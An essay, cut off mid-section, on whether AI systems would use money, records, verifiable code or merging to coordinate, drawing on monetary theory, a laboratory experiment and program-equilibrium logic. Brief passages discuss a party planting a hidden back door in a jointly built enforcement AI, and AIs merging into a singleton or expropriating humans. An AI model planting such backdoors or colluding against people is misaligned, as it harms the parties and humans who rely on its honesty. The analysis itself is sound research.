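# Money, Verifiable Commitments and Merging as Ways for AI Systems to Coordinate

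## The question and the ideas it rests on

Two AI systems with different goals can often each get more of what they want by helping one another than by working alone. People mostly rely on money for this, which lets a buyer get help from a seller who doesn't care about the buyer's plans. Software has options that people lack, because another party can copy a program, inspect it, or build a new one to an agreed design. It is an open question whether AI systems with those options would still have any use for money. Wei Dai (2008) posed an early version of that question in *trade or merge?*, a message sent that July to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. Dai, a computer engineer who had earlier designed a digital cash scheme called b-money, began by discussing companies.

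Two corporations that could gain from working together can trade or merge. If they trade, they bear the cost of bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't (economists call this asymmetric information). Merging removes some of these costs but adds others. A carmaker that buys its battery supplier no longer haggles over the price of batteries, but it must manage a battery division whose head may care more about the division's budget than about the cars. Economists call the resulting losses, and the expense of the supervision that limits them, agency costs.

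Dai suggested that two AIs face the same choice but may have more reason to merge. To do so, they would build a third AI that tries to optimize a weighted average of their utility functions (a utility function scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them), then hand over to it everything they know and own. This successor would have no division heads with private ambitions, so the agency costs wouldn't recur every year. The two original AIs would only need to check, while the successor was being built, that it would pursue the agreed goal. Dai thought this much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

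He then extrapolated much further, suggesting that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a "singleton", one agent in control of everything. He did recognize that a variant of this process could stall. In this variant, minds that cannot merge but can rewrite themselves might all adopt the same combined utility function, with a trusted third party to verify and enforce the change. Once only two such blocs remain, no third party is left to do this.

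Dai did not estimate any of these costs, and he hedged his conclusion with "it may be that". The conclusion rests on the guess that joint construction is easy to check. The two AIs would also still have to bargain over the weights, though only once instead of at every deal.

### Would capable agents need a currency?

If Dai's reasoning holds, sufficiently capable AIs would need no currency, because no payments are made within a single agent. The same might be true under less drastic arrangements, where the agents stay separate but read one another's code or bind themselves to a joint plan. Dai wrote about trade and, in a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, about law, but he did not mention currency in either place. In the later post, he argued that AIs that can combine their utility functions will have "no reason to use laws" to keep the peace among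 themselves. His argument about law extends easily to currency, because a payment is only worth having if the payee can keep it and spend it, and among humans property law is mostly what secures this.

The opposing position is that money stays useful wherever trust, verification and negotiation take significant effort or resources, and that they will do so even for very capable agents. *The case for AI property rights*, by Guive Assadi, comes close to this position, although it defends property rights rather than money as such. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. He agrees with Dai's side that AIs with no coordination problems would have no reason to preserve property, because the purpose of property is to solve those problems. But he denies that the problems will go away. He notes that bargaining theory finds two obstacles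 that remain even between perfectly rational parties. One party may be unable to reveal what it can really do without giving up a strategic advantage, and both may be unable to guarantee that they will honour the deal later.

The sharpest disagreement with Dai is about joint construction, the stage he found easy. Assadi considers "treaty bots", AIs that the parties to an agreement design together to enforce it, and warns that one party could plant a hidden vulnerability or back door during construction. A less sophisticated party might lack the skill to find it. Assadi adds that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, more like brains than like software whose behaviour anyone can formally prove. Dai was writing in 2008, before neural networks dominated the field, and it isn't clear how far his confidence about checking a new AI applies to a system that is trained rather than written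 line by line.

Assadi was blunter on a podcast about AI risk, in AXRP's *48* (2026), where he said that merging "seems stupid to me" and that he couldn't see the point of it. Part of his complaint was about averaging the parameters of two neural networks, which as far as he knew nobody does in a working product. That objection doesn't apply to Dai's merged AI, which is a new agent with a blended goal and needn't come from averaging anything inside the old ones. For Dai, the point of merging is to save on transaction costs. But Assadi also described a tool he did find useful: before starting a business with someone, he would like to simulate that person in a thousand scenarios to see whether they would defraud him. So one can doubt mergers and still expect AIs to be much better than people at knowing whom to trust. That knowledge would lower the transaction costs of ordinary trade too, so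 it doesn't obviously favour either position.

*The Singularity Will Not Eliminate Money* gives another argument for the survival of money, based on scarcity rather than trust. It argues that however much intelligent matter a future civilization makes, the amount will be finite and somebody will want more, and that land on Earth and influence over public policy will also stay scarce. This seems right, but scarcity alone doesn't seem enough to make money necessary. A merged agent would also have to choose how to use finite matter, but it could follow its own ranking of uses without paying anyone. Money is needed only when separate agents have claims on the same scarce thing and no easier way to settle who gets it.

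Current practice does not settle the question. AI agents can already pay for data and computing through x402, a protocol that builds payment in stablecoins (digital tokens pegged to an ordinary currency) into a web request. Noah Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, counted about $52.7 million across 198.9 million such settlements, or roughly 26 cents each, and concluded that most of the volume did not come from AI agents and that much of it was not commerce. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, warn against treating the number of settlements as a measure of adoption, because an interested party can manufacture them. Even an accurate count would be weak evidence of what AI systems would choose for themselves, since people designed the payment systems and gave the agents their wallets.

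### What hangs on the answer

Suppose an AI system has a lot of money and wants as many paperclips as possible, the stock example of an odd goal in writing on AI risk. Assadi points out that it could work, invest, and use its money to buy paperclips. Where agents accept payment, it can also hire systems that have no interest in paperclips, because they can spend the fee on their own projects. Its wealth therefore gives it influence over nearly any agent with something to sell.

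The same balance might buy nothing among agents that deal through pacts or mergers. The other parties would want to know what the paperclip maximizer can contribute, what damage it could threaten if they left it out, and what it can prove about its future conduct. Physical assets would still count, because Dai's merging AIs hand theirs over. A system that owns data centres or power stations would therefore have something to offer whatever happened to currency. Wealth that consists of claims on others, such as deposits and bonds, is at risk because it is worth something only as long as the others honour those claims.

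Humans could end up holding a lot of claims like that. In his later post, Dai quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who compares the arrival of vastly capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. We would have few skills to offer, so we would mostly care that the inhabitants respect property, and if they used the same law among themselves as with us, our "retirement income" could buy a lot. Dai answers that AIs able to merge won't need law among themselves, so working to preserve our legal institutions for their sake would likely be futile. Assadi thinks nearly the opposite, that AIs dependent on property would hesitate to expropriate humans for fear of being next, and that they would depend on it because they had not solved their coordination problems another way.

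### Some terms from game theory

A *utility function* assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the possible outcomes' numbers weighted by their probabilities. Different agents' numbers have no common scale, so a 5 for one agent doesn't necessarily represent the same amount as a 5 for another.

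Real AI systems may not have an explicit utility function anywhere inside them. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* suggests that if they don't, saying they could combine their utility functions is not much better than saying humans could combine theirs, and an AI reading another's source code may be like a human looking at someone's MRI scan. A worked example only requires that an agent choose consistently, as if it were maximizing a utility function. That may not be enough for an actual merger, because somebody has to find the functions to be averaged.

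The *prisoner's dilemma* is the standard example of two agents who fail to cooperate although both would gain from it. Each chooses whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better for A either way, and B's situation is the same, so both defect and get 1 each. This is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices at which no player can gain by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. Moving to mutual cooperation would raise both payoffs from 1 to 2. That would be a *Pareto improvement*, a change that leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off. But mutual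 cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could then get 3 by switching to defection.

Greater intelligence does not help by itself. Two flawless reasoners who play this game once, with no way to make one choice depend on the other, still end up with 1 each. To reach 2 each, they need something that changes the game, such as an enforceable promise, a future in which the other can retaliate, or a way for each to see what the other is going to do. The dispute about money is largely about which of these will be available to AI systems, and how easily.

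### What money does

Three roles of money matter for this question. As a *medium of exchange*, money lets someone sell to one party and buy from another. As a *unit of account*, it is the common measure for prices and costs. As a *store of value*, it stores buying power for later use. Gold historically filled all three roles, as OpenStax's *Defining Money by Its Functions* notes.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, gives a hypothetical example of AI agents using a medium of exchange. Two personal assistants, acting for different users, try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One gives way, and the other compensates it in a virtual currency made for agents. The assistant that gave way can then use the payment to compensate different agents in a request that matters more to its user. A promised favour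 would be less useful, because the assistant that owed it might never have anything the other wanted.

How much the unit of account matters to an AI is less obvious. The usual argument for having one is that it simplifies bookkeeping. An economy with 100 goods has 4,950 exchange rates between pairs of goods, but it needs only 99 prices if one of the goods serves as the measure. *Why We Use Money?* points this out in retelling the case for a common medium made by William Stanley Jevons, a nineteenth-century English economist. The simplification helps a shopkeeper, but a computer can easily keep track of 4,950 ratios, so AI systems would need a better reason to use a common measure.

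The same object can be money in one transaction and not in another, depending on how people use it. The economist David Andolfatto (2012) defines money as an object that circulates as a means of payment across a sequence of spot exchanges, in which both sides hand over their part at once. In his models the object is a claim on an asset that earns income, so people might well want it for its own sake. It works as money to the extent that a seller takes it in order to pass it on, expecting the next seller to accept it too.

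### Three agents in a circle

Jevons pointed out that barter requires two people who each have what the other wants, a condition called the double coincidence of wants. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell extended this to three people and three goods, a pattern Andolfatto calls Wicksell's triangle. It is about the smallest case in which money is useful, and it applies equally to AI systems and farmers.

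Call the agents A, B and C. A wants what B makes, B wants what C makes, and C wants what A makes. Each delivery costs the supplier 2 and is worth 5 to the receiver. Write *d* = 1 if an agent delivers and 0 if it does not, and *r* = 1 if it receives what it wants and 0 if it does not. Its payoff is then

5*r* − 2*d*.

If all three deliver, goods go from B to A, from C to B and from A to C, and each agent ends up with 5 − 2 = 3. If nobody delivers, each has 0, so the full circle is a Pareto improvement on doing nothing. But no two agents can both gain by trading only with each other. B could supply A, for instance, but A makes nothing that B wants, so B would lose 2 and get nothing in return. The other two pairs have the same problem.

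The incentives within the circle resemble those of the prisoner's dilemma. An agent gets 5 if it receives without delivering, 3 if it does both, 0 if it does neither, and −2 if it delivers without receiving. If the agents choose once and independently, each gets 2 more by not delivering, whatever the others do, so the only Nash equilibrium is for none of them to deliver.

The circle also has a difficulty that the two-player game does not. If A goes first and supplies C, C benefits but has nothing A wants. Only B can reward A, and A has done nothing for B.

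## Money as a substitute for records and promises

In the circle of three agents, A will supply C only if doing so makes a later delivery from B more likely. A binding promise, a public record of who has delivered, or a token that B will accept could each create that link. Economists in one branch of monetary theory study which of these can replace the others.

Economists in this field ask whether money is *essential*, meaning that it lets agents reach some good outcome they could not reach otherwise (Wallace, 2014, *Optima in heterogeneous-agent monetary economies*). This is a stricter test than whether people use money or find it convenient. Money would not be essential in a small village where recording trades in a shared notebook would work just as well, even if the residents kept paying each other in coins out of habit.

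According to Wallace, money can pass this test only if there is a double-coincidence problem, as in the circle, and agents are at least partly ignorant of what others have done. He also assumes that nobody can commit to future actions. If agents can commit, or if everyone can see everyone's past conduct, the argument that money is essential fails.

### If the agents can commit

Suppose A, B and C can sign a contract that obliges each of them to deliver, but only once all three have signed. If one refuses, the contract binds nobody and each gets 0. If all sign, each gets 3, so no agent can lose by signing. A token would add nothing, because the contract already removes the temptation to take a delivery without making one, and it solves A's problem of getting repaid by a stranger by obliging B to deliver to A.

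Kocherlakota and Wallace (1996) argue in *Optimal Allocations With Incomplete Record-Keeping and No Commitment* that money would also not be essential if an outside enforcer could dictate what happens whenever two agents meet, because the enforcer could order each producer to supply each consumer. Kocherlakota (1998) adds in *The Technological Role of Fiat Money* that tokens used for bookkeeping under such enforcement look more like bonds than money, because the enforcer guarantees them.

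Monetary economists therefore assume, without deriving it, that commitment is impossible. This is reasonable for strangers who meet only once in a market, but whether it holds for AI systems is a large part of the dispute. If AI systems can easily make binding commitments, the rest of the theory doesn't apply to them, however bad their records are.

### One token in the circle

Now suppose there is no contract and each agent sees only its own dealings, so B doesn't know whether A ever supplied C. The agents trade in rounds of one delivery each, and trade continues after each round with probability *δ*. A starts with a token whose only use is to be passed on.

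In the first round, A offers the token to B, who supplies A and takes it. In the second, B offers it to C, who supplies B. In the third, C offers it to A, who supplies C and has the token again. Every agent has made one delivery and received one, although no two of them could have bartered directly.

B's decision in the first round shows when this works. Supplying A costs B 2 now. The token will get B a delivery worth 5 in the next round, if there is a next round. B should accept if

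5*δ* − 2 ≥ 0, that is, *δ* ≥ 0.4.

B can't do better by stalling. Let *V* be B's expected payoff from the point when A asks it to sell, assuming everyone keeps accepting the token. B loses 2 by selling, gets 5 a round later with probability *δ*, and is asked to sell again three rounds after the first request if the game lasts that long. So *V* = −2 + 5*δ* + *δ*³*V*, which gives *V* = (5*δ* − 2)/(1 − *δ*³). If B refuses once, A keeps the token and asks again next round, so refusing is worth *δV*. That is less than *V* whenever *δ* is above 0.4, because *V* is then positive. The holder of the token has no reason to hoard it either, because 5 now is better than 5 later.

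The calculation assumes that C will accept the token from B. C will do so only if it expects A to accept it, and A must expect the same of B. If B thinks C will refuse, B should refuse too, so there is a second equilibrium in which the token is worthless and nobody delivers anything. High patience allows the token to circulate but does not guarantee that it will.

A known final round is worse, because nobody would accept the token in that round, so nobody would accept it in the round before, and so on back to the start. Dentler (2026) points out in the lecture notes *Money Is Memory* that the same reasoning applies to any system of gifts that depends on future reward. People can still accept a bond when the end date is known, because its last holder can redeem it, but somebody then has to make the issuer pay. AI agents that come together for a single project with a fixed deadline would have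 a known final round, unless they could spend their earnings elsewhere afterwards.

### Replacing the token with a history

Kocherlakota showed that agents who cannot commit do not need money if they know enough about the past. In his example, John has apples and wants bananas, Paul wants apples but has no bananas, and George has bananas. With money, Paul buys apples from John, and John uses the money to buy bananas from George. Kocherlakota suggests thinking of John's sale as a gift to Paul, for which George later rewards John. The money only lets George know that John made the gift. If George could see this for himself, he could give John the bananas without being paid.

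*Money is Memory* (1996, published in a journal in 1998) formalizes this idea. It defines memory as an agent's knowledge of the full history of everyone with whom it has had direct or indirect contact. It defines money as an object in fixed supply that nobody wants for its own sake and that has no use in production. The main proposition is that agents with memory can achieve any allocation (a full account of who produces and consumes what) that they can achieve with money, even though they cannot commit in either case.

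The proof works by imitation:

1. Start with an economy in which money circulates and nobody gains by changing their behaviour.
2. Remove the money and let everyone see the history of all transfers.
3. From that history, work out how much money each agent would now be holding. Kocherlakota calls the result an imaginary balance sheet, on which a giver's balance rises and a receiver's falls.
4. Have each agent act as it would have acted if those balances were real money.

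An agent that refuses to deliver gets no increase in its imaginary balance, so its next supplier turns it away, as a supplier would turn away a buyer with no money. Every choice leads to the same gains and losses as it would with money, so the best choice is also the same.

In the circle, the history only needs to show who delivered last. After B supplies A, B is in credit on the record, and C supplies B because doing so puts C in credit with A. C need not feel grateful to B or have promised it anything. B still gives up 2 now for a probability *δ* of receiving a delivery worth 5, so the threshold for *δ* is again 0.4.

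### Why money cannot always replace a record

The reverse of the proposition holds in some environments and fails in others. Dentler gives a case in which it fails, with the same circle of wants but many agents of each type, who meet at random in pairs. An agent loses 0.2 by producing a good and gains 1 by consuming the one it wants. In the version with money, half the agents start with one token, nobody can hold two, and an agent with a token can't produce. An agent with a token can therefore buy only when it meets someone who makes what it wants and has no token, which has a 1 in 6 chance of happening each round.

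With a full record, agents can instead follow a rule that each supplies any partner who wants its product, and all trade stops for good if anyone refuses. The chance of consuming rises to 1 in 3. Agents will keep to this rule if they put a weight of at least 0.43 on the next round, compared with 0.6 for money. Both systems work at a weight of 0.7, but an agent's expected lifetime payoff is higher with the record, at 0.89. With money, it is 0.41 if the agent starts with a token and 0.03 if it doesn't.

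As Dentler says, some of this gap comes from the one-token limit, which is there to keep the model simple. But money also has a more basic limitation, which is that an agent can earn it only for what it has already done. An agent that has run out of money can't buy, even if it was just unlucky in whom it met. A supplier who can see the agent's whole history could serve it anyway, in effect giving it credit.

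Kocherlakota notes an exception to his result, which he credits to two colleagues. More information can be harmful when agents have fixed traits that they would rather keep private. In his example, an insurer that could see all of someone's medical purchases might infer a genetic predisposition to heart disease and refuse cover, whereas the amount of money in the person's pocket usually reveals much less. AI systems might have similar reasons to avoid a complete public record. Competitors could learn what a system is building from a log of everything it has bought, so the system might accept less efficient trade in exchange for some privacy.

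### Records that are late or incomplete

The theorem compares money with a perfect record, but real records are imperfect in several ways, including delay. Kocherlakota and Wallace studied delay in a larger version of the circle, with three or more types of agent that meet randomly in pairs. At the start of each round, there is a probability *p* that the public record updates to include everything that has happened so far. Otherwise it stays the same. The average delay is 1/*p* rounds, during which an agent that has refused to deliver can keep trading undetected. Once the record shows a refusal, all agents stop trading permanently.

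For sufficiently patient agents, they found that the best arrangement depends on *p*:

- If the record never updates, all trade should go through money.
- If it updates in every round, or nearly every round, money has no role.
- If it updates only rarely, the best arrangement combines money with some deliveries that nobody pays for, which they describe as a form of credit.

Fast computer records do not by themselves settle this, because *p* is the chance of an update per round of trade. If AI systems trade a thousand times as often as people do, a record that updates a thousand times as fast leaves *p* unchanged. Kocherlakota and Wallace also treat the record as free. They suggest that a richer model would let agents choose how good a record to keep, with better records costing more.

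*Money versus Memory II* (Araujo and Camargo, 2009) examines what a record needs to contain. Its first result weakens the case for money, because a record of only an agent's own conduct in the previous round can be enough for the best possible outcome if agents are patient. The record allows a punishment that exactly cancels the gain from skipping a delivery. Suppose an agent in the circle skips a delivery, saving 2, and will certainly want something next round. If *δ* is 0.8 and its next supplier turns it away half the time, it loses 0.8 × 0.5 × 5 = 2 on average, so skipping gains it nothing. The exact balance matters because it leaves suppliers indifferent between serving and refusing, so they are willing to serve reliable partners and turn away some of the unreliable ones.

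But this works only if the record also includes each agent's opportunities. Suppose it lists only deliveries, and an agent's entry for last round is blank. The agent may have refused a request, or it may have met nobody who wanted what it makes. Its next partner can't tell which. If partners punish every blank, innocent agents suffer and good trades don't happen. If they ignore blanks, nobody has any reason to deliver. Araujo and Camargo prove that with such a record, no equilibrium achieves the best outcome in any economy where some agents sometimes have nothing useful to supply.

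Money can do better here, which is surprising given Kocherlakota's theorem. In Araujo and Camargo's example, agents live for two rounds, supplying when young and consuming when old. An old agent gives its token to the young agent it meets unless that agent could have supplied it and refused. A young agent that can't make what the old agent wants therefore still gets a token and can buy later. The old agent is willing to give the token away because it is about to leave the economy and loses nothing by doing so. Araujo and Camargo admit that this feature is peculiar to their example, but they cite a later result by Kocherlakota that money can achieve the same thing much more generally if it is perfectly divisible. In that result, agents make payments of such precise sizes that the digits of an agent's balance encode its entire history, which would be unworkable for people but perhaps not for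 software.

The difference between refusing work and having no opportunity to work would matter for AI systems that sell services to one another. A server's log of completed jobs does not show how many requests the server turned down. Dentler observes that a blockchain, the public ledger behind stablecoins, is close to the record in Kocherlakota's theory. But a payment ledger alone shows only that one account paid another. Someone would have to add the requests, the refusals and the quality of the work.

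### Cooperation with neither money nor a public record

Money may not be essential even where commitment is impossible and records are poor. Wallace says the conditions he lists are "far from sufficient", and the circle shows why. Suppose all three agents deliver in every round, with no token or public record, and each will keep delivering until its own supplier fails to deliver, then stop for good.

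If B stops delivering, A goes without in that round and stops supplying C in the next. C then stops supplying B in the round after that. B gets two free deliveries, so it saves 2 in every round but loses 5 in every round from the third onwards. It gains nothing by stopping if 5*δ*² ≥ 2, or *δ* is at least about 0.63. If each agent instead has a token to spend in every round, the threshold is still 0.4. Money is therefore essential for full trade in this circle only if *δ* lies between 0.4 and about 0.63. Above that, the threat of retaliation passing round the circle can sustain trade without money.

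In a bigger circle, retaliation takes longer to reach the agent that failed to deliver. The threshold rises to about 0.90 with ten agents and about 0.99 with a hundred, while the threshold for tokens stays at 0.4. Under this rule, a single delivery lost by accident would also end all trade. Money therefore has a clearer advantage in large groups and where mistakes happen. A public record would help with both problems, and it may not need to cover everyone. In *Limited memory and the essentiality of money*, Araujo and Camargo find that in a large population with random meetings, a suitable social norm can achieve the best outcome as long as some fraction of the agents, however small, have public histories.

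This makes it puzzling that people use money so much. In *Monetary Trading*, Carmona (2003) suggests that the reason has to do with simplicity. He represents each way of trading as a machine with a limited number of internal states, and he rules out machines with any state they could leave and never return to. This excludes strategies that threaten permanent punishment, because if everyone behaves, the punishment is never used and a simpler machine would do equally well. Carmona proves that, among the self-enforcing, symmetric strategies that remain, trading with money gives each agent at least as high a payoff as any other strategy of the same complexity. His model has only two agents, and each sees everything the other does, so the result does not depend on poor records.

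An AI system could presumably store a few extra states easily, which weakens this argument. But storage may not be the only problem. An agent that learned its behaviour in a setting where nobody defects will have had no practice at punishing defection, so others can't rely on it to punish them and the threat doesn't deter them much.

### A test with people

*Money is more than memory* (Bigoni, Camera and Casari, 2020) tested what people actually achieve, not just what they could achieve in theory, when they have tokens, a public record, or neither. The participants were 456 students at Purdue and Chapman universities, who played in anonymous groups of eight. In each period, a computer randomly paired four producers with four consumers, and everyone switched roles in the next period.

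Only the producer had a real choice. If it helped, the consumer got 20 points and the producer got 0. If it didn't, the consumer got 4 and the producer got 6. Helping therefore lowered the producer's score by 6 points and raised the consumer's by 16, and a calculation like the one for the circle gives a threshold of 6/16 = 0.375. Each game lasted at least 20 periods and then continued with probability 0.75 after every period, well above the threshold. So full cooperation was an equilibrium in every version of the experiment, as was no cooperation. Each session had five games, and the computer regrouped the players after each one so that nobody met the same person in two games.

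In all versions, players learned after each period whether all four pairs had ended with the same result, so they could tell that somebody had refused to help but not who. In the token version, each of the four initial consumers also received a worthless electronic "ticket". The instructions never mentioned money, buying or selling. Consumers could offer a ticket in return for help, give it away, or give it only to producers who refused to help.

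In the record version, the computer kept a balance for each player, starting at 1 for initial consumers and 0 for initial producers. Each act of help raised the helper's balance by one and lowered the receiver's by one, and balances could go below zero. Players could see whether a partner's balance was positive, but not how large it was. That information was enough to reproduce trade with tokens, because a producer with no credit could choose to help only partners who had some.

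The table shows the share of meetings in which the producer helped during the fifth and last game. Each version had only 24 returning players, who had taken part in that version before.

| Version | First-time players | Returning players |
|---|---|---|
| Neither tokens nor record | 47% | 28.8% |
| Record | 60% | 55.4% |
| Tokens | 72% | 94.6% |
| Tokens and record | 62% | 85.8% |

Both tools helped, but tokens helped more, and the gap was much larger among returning players. The players had to learn to use the tokens. Bigoni and colleagues estimate that in the first game, cooperation was about 15 percentage points *lower* with tokens than with neither tool. They take this as evidence that players weren't just applying habits from everyday life, which should have shown up immediately.

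Players who rarely helped earned the most when there were no tokens, whether or not there was a record. With tokens they earned the least, and only 8% of players behaved that way.

### Why the tokens worked better

Bigoni and colleagues attribute the difference to the scarcity of tokens. A player who refuses to help gets no token and so has nothing to offer when it next needs help. A producer who helps this player anyway also gets no token and ends up in the same position. Both lose out without anyone having to decide to punish them. Under the record, by contrast, helping a player deep in debt raised the helper's balance as much as helping one in credit, so a player who wanted a better balance had a reason to help anybody. Generous players built up large balances that were of little use to them, and free riders ran up large debts.

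Another version of the experiment, with 48 players, tested this explanation by letting consumers who had run out of tokens create new ones. Cooperation fell below the level in the record version, and regular trade for tokens did not develop. If tokens worked only because handing something over feels like a fair exchange, the change should have made little difference.

They also estimated the share of players who nearly always helped partners with no token or credit. It was 22% with scarce tokens, 33% with unlimited tokens and 45% with the record. In their model, a share *p* of such players raises the minimum chance of continuing needed for trade from 0.375 to 0.375/(1 − *p*). At 45%, the minimum is about 0.68, which is still below the actual chance of 0.75. So indiscriminate helpers made free riding more attractive in the record version, but cooperation was still possible, and the players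 could have done better than they did.

Giving players both tokens and a record did not help either. They traded tokens and mostly ignored the record, and first-time players cooperated less than those who had only tokens. Bigoni and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of settling on one system when two are available.

My main reservation about reading this as evidence against records is that the record contained very little information, though it would be unfair to fault the design for that.

 

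Players could not distinguish a partner who had given help one more time than they had received it from one who had given it ten more times. They also could not see whether someone had refused out of greed or because the person asking was a free rider. Kocherlakota's memory includes all of this information. Bigoni and colleagues deliberately kept the record minimal because exact balances might have let players recognise each other, and they acknowledge that the records that worked best in earlier experiments included clues about why someone had refused. Their result concerns whether people make good use of a minimal record, so it does not contradict Kocherlakota's theorem, which concerns only which outcomes are possible.

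A small rule change would probably have closed much of the gap. If the computer had credited players only for helping someone with a positive balance, the record would have created the same incentives as the tokens. But those credits would then have been money in the form of ledger entries, because they would have been scarce and players would have wanted them, knowing that later partners would honour them. The scarcity of credit seems to matter, while it makes little difference whether the credit is an object or a number in a database.

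People also started using worthless tokens without being told to in two other experiments that Bigoni and colleagues cite, Camera, Casari and Bigoni's *Money and trust among strangers* (2013) and Duffy and Puzzello's *Gift Exchange versus Monetary Exchange* (2014). The 2013 experiment compared groups of 4, 8 and 32, and group size affected neither how often people traded with tokens nor how efficient the outcome was. This is some evidence that the results are not specific to groups of eight, although 32 people is still far fewer than in a real economy.

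### From students to AI systems

Kocherlakota's theorem applies fairly directly to AI systems because its proof uses nothing specific to humans. The proof requires agents that choose consistently, care about the future and know the relevant history. The experiment is harder to apply. All its groups could have reached full cooperation, and those that didn't had failed to settle on a good rule. The students could not talk to each other and had to find a rule by trial and error. AI systems could discuss the rule beforehand, and copies of one model might all arrive at the same rule independently. Systems from rival developers, meeting for the first time, would have less of this advantage.

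AI systems might share some of the students' weaknesses. An assistant trained to help whoever asks would behave like the players who made free riding worthwhile by helping regardless of credit. Language models are also trained on a great deal of writing about money, so if they adopted tokens quickly, this could reflect human habits in their training data rather than an advantage of tokens for AI systems. Researchers have begun to give language models reputation records, which provides better evidence than extrapolating from students.

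Records also require a way to identify participants. This wasn't a problem in the laboratory, where the computer identified each player and attached every balance to the right person. But a program that can open a new account under a new name can leave a bad history behind, so a record deters cheating only if others treat newcomers with suspicion. Honest newcomers would then have to deliver first and be rewarded later. A seller who takes tokens doesn't need to know who is paying, only that the tokens are genuine and that the seller will be able to keep and spend them.

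## Cooperation between programs that can read each other

An AI agent with no record and no tokens could convince a partner that it will keep its promises by showing the partner its code. Code determines what the agent would do in any situation, including those its record doesn't cover. If each agent's code also makes its help depend on what the other's code will do, an agent that plans to cheat loses its partner's help in the same encounter, so the two can cooperate without a payment or a second encounter.

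*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gave this idea its usual form. It starts from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In the paper's example, two programmers each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both gain if both open their space, but each would most like to use the other's and keep their own closed, so they face a prisoner's dilemma.

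Any game has a corresponding *program game*, in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action directly. Each program receives the text of the others as input and outputs an action for its player. A *program equilibrium* is a set of programs such that no player could do better by submitting a different one while the others keep theirs. This definition assumes that the text each program receives is the code that actually runs. With real AI systems, someone would have to check that.

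### Cooperating only with a copy

Tennenholtz's simplest program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. In the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If players A and B both submit this program, the texts match and each gets 2. If A submits anything else, B's program defects and A gets at most 1. So neither player gains by switching programs, even though they play only once. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces the idea back to work by Preston McAfee in 1984.

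Copy-checking programs cooperate only if their text matches exactly. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs. Two copy-checking programs written in different programming languages would also defect against each other. The designers therefore have to agree on every character beforehand, which may be easy for two teams in one company but is hard for rivals who have never spoken. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, because no program can get a payoff above 1 against a program that always defects.

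### Cooperating when the other's cooperation is provable

Critch's alternative responds to what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written. It searches for a mathematical proof, at most *k* characters long, that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. No opponent can exploit this program, provided the rules of proof are sound (they never prove anything false), because it cooperates only after proving that the other will too.

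When two such programs meet, both cooperate if *k* is large enough. Each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so the natural guess is that both searches run out and both programs defect. Critch says he has asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what happens, and that all of them got it wrong at first without a hint.

The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic that Martin Löb published in 1955. By this theorem, you can prove any statement S if you can prove that *if S has a proof, then S is true*.

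Let S be the statement "both programs cooperate". If S has a proof, both programs' searches will find it, so both will cooperate and S will be true. This implication follows from the programs' code, so it is provable. By Löb's theorem, S therefore has a proof, so both searches find it and both programs cooperate.

To see why the theorem holds, let L be the sentence "if L has a proof, then S is true". Logicians have a standard method for building sentences that refer to themselves like this.

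1. Suppose L has a proof. Then one can also prove that L has a proof. Putting this together with L gives S, so S has a proof too.
2. We already know that if S has a proof, S is true.
3. Combining these, if L has a proof, S is true. But this is exactly what L claims, so we have just proved L.
4. Since L has a proof, step 1 gives us a proof of S.

The argument doesn't prove everything, because step 2 is usually unavailable. Critch's example is the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture in mathematics. Here step 2 would be the claim that the hypothesis is true if it has a proof. If mathematicians could prove that claim inside their own system, they could also prove the hypothesis, even if it were false. For the two programs, step 2 holds because their code makes them act on any proof they find.

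Löb's original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, but no real program can search forever. Critch's main contribution was a version for proofs of limited length. His result covers pairs of programs with different code, as long as each cooperates when it finds a short enough proof that the other will cooperate. These programs are still far from practical. The one in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) tries every possible string of characters in alphabetical order until it finds a valid proof.

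Critch and colleagues also study a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Two copies of it defect against each other, even though the rule looks friendlier. The logic is the same with the actions swapped. A proof that both defect would make both defect, so such a proof exists.

They left open what happens when this trusting program meets the cautious one that demands proof of cooperation. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) settled this for one proof system in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in one program produces the other, and turns any proof about one into an equally long proof about the other. The two must therefore take opposite actions. Since nobody can exploit the cautious program, it must be the one to defect. It gets 3 and the trusting program gets 0,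 so a program written with good intentions can still get a bad result.

### Copying what a simulation does

It may be infeasible to prove what another agent will do if that agent is a large neural network, because its behaviour is hard to derive from its parameters. One can still run the network and see what it does. But if A's program always ran B's, and B's always ran A's, neither would ever finish.

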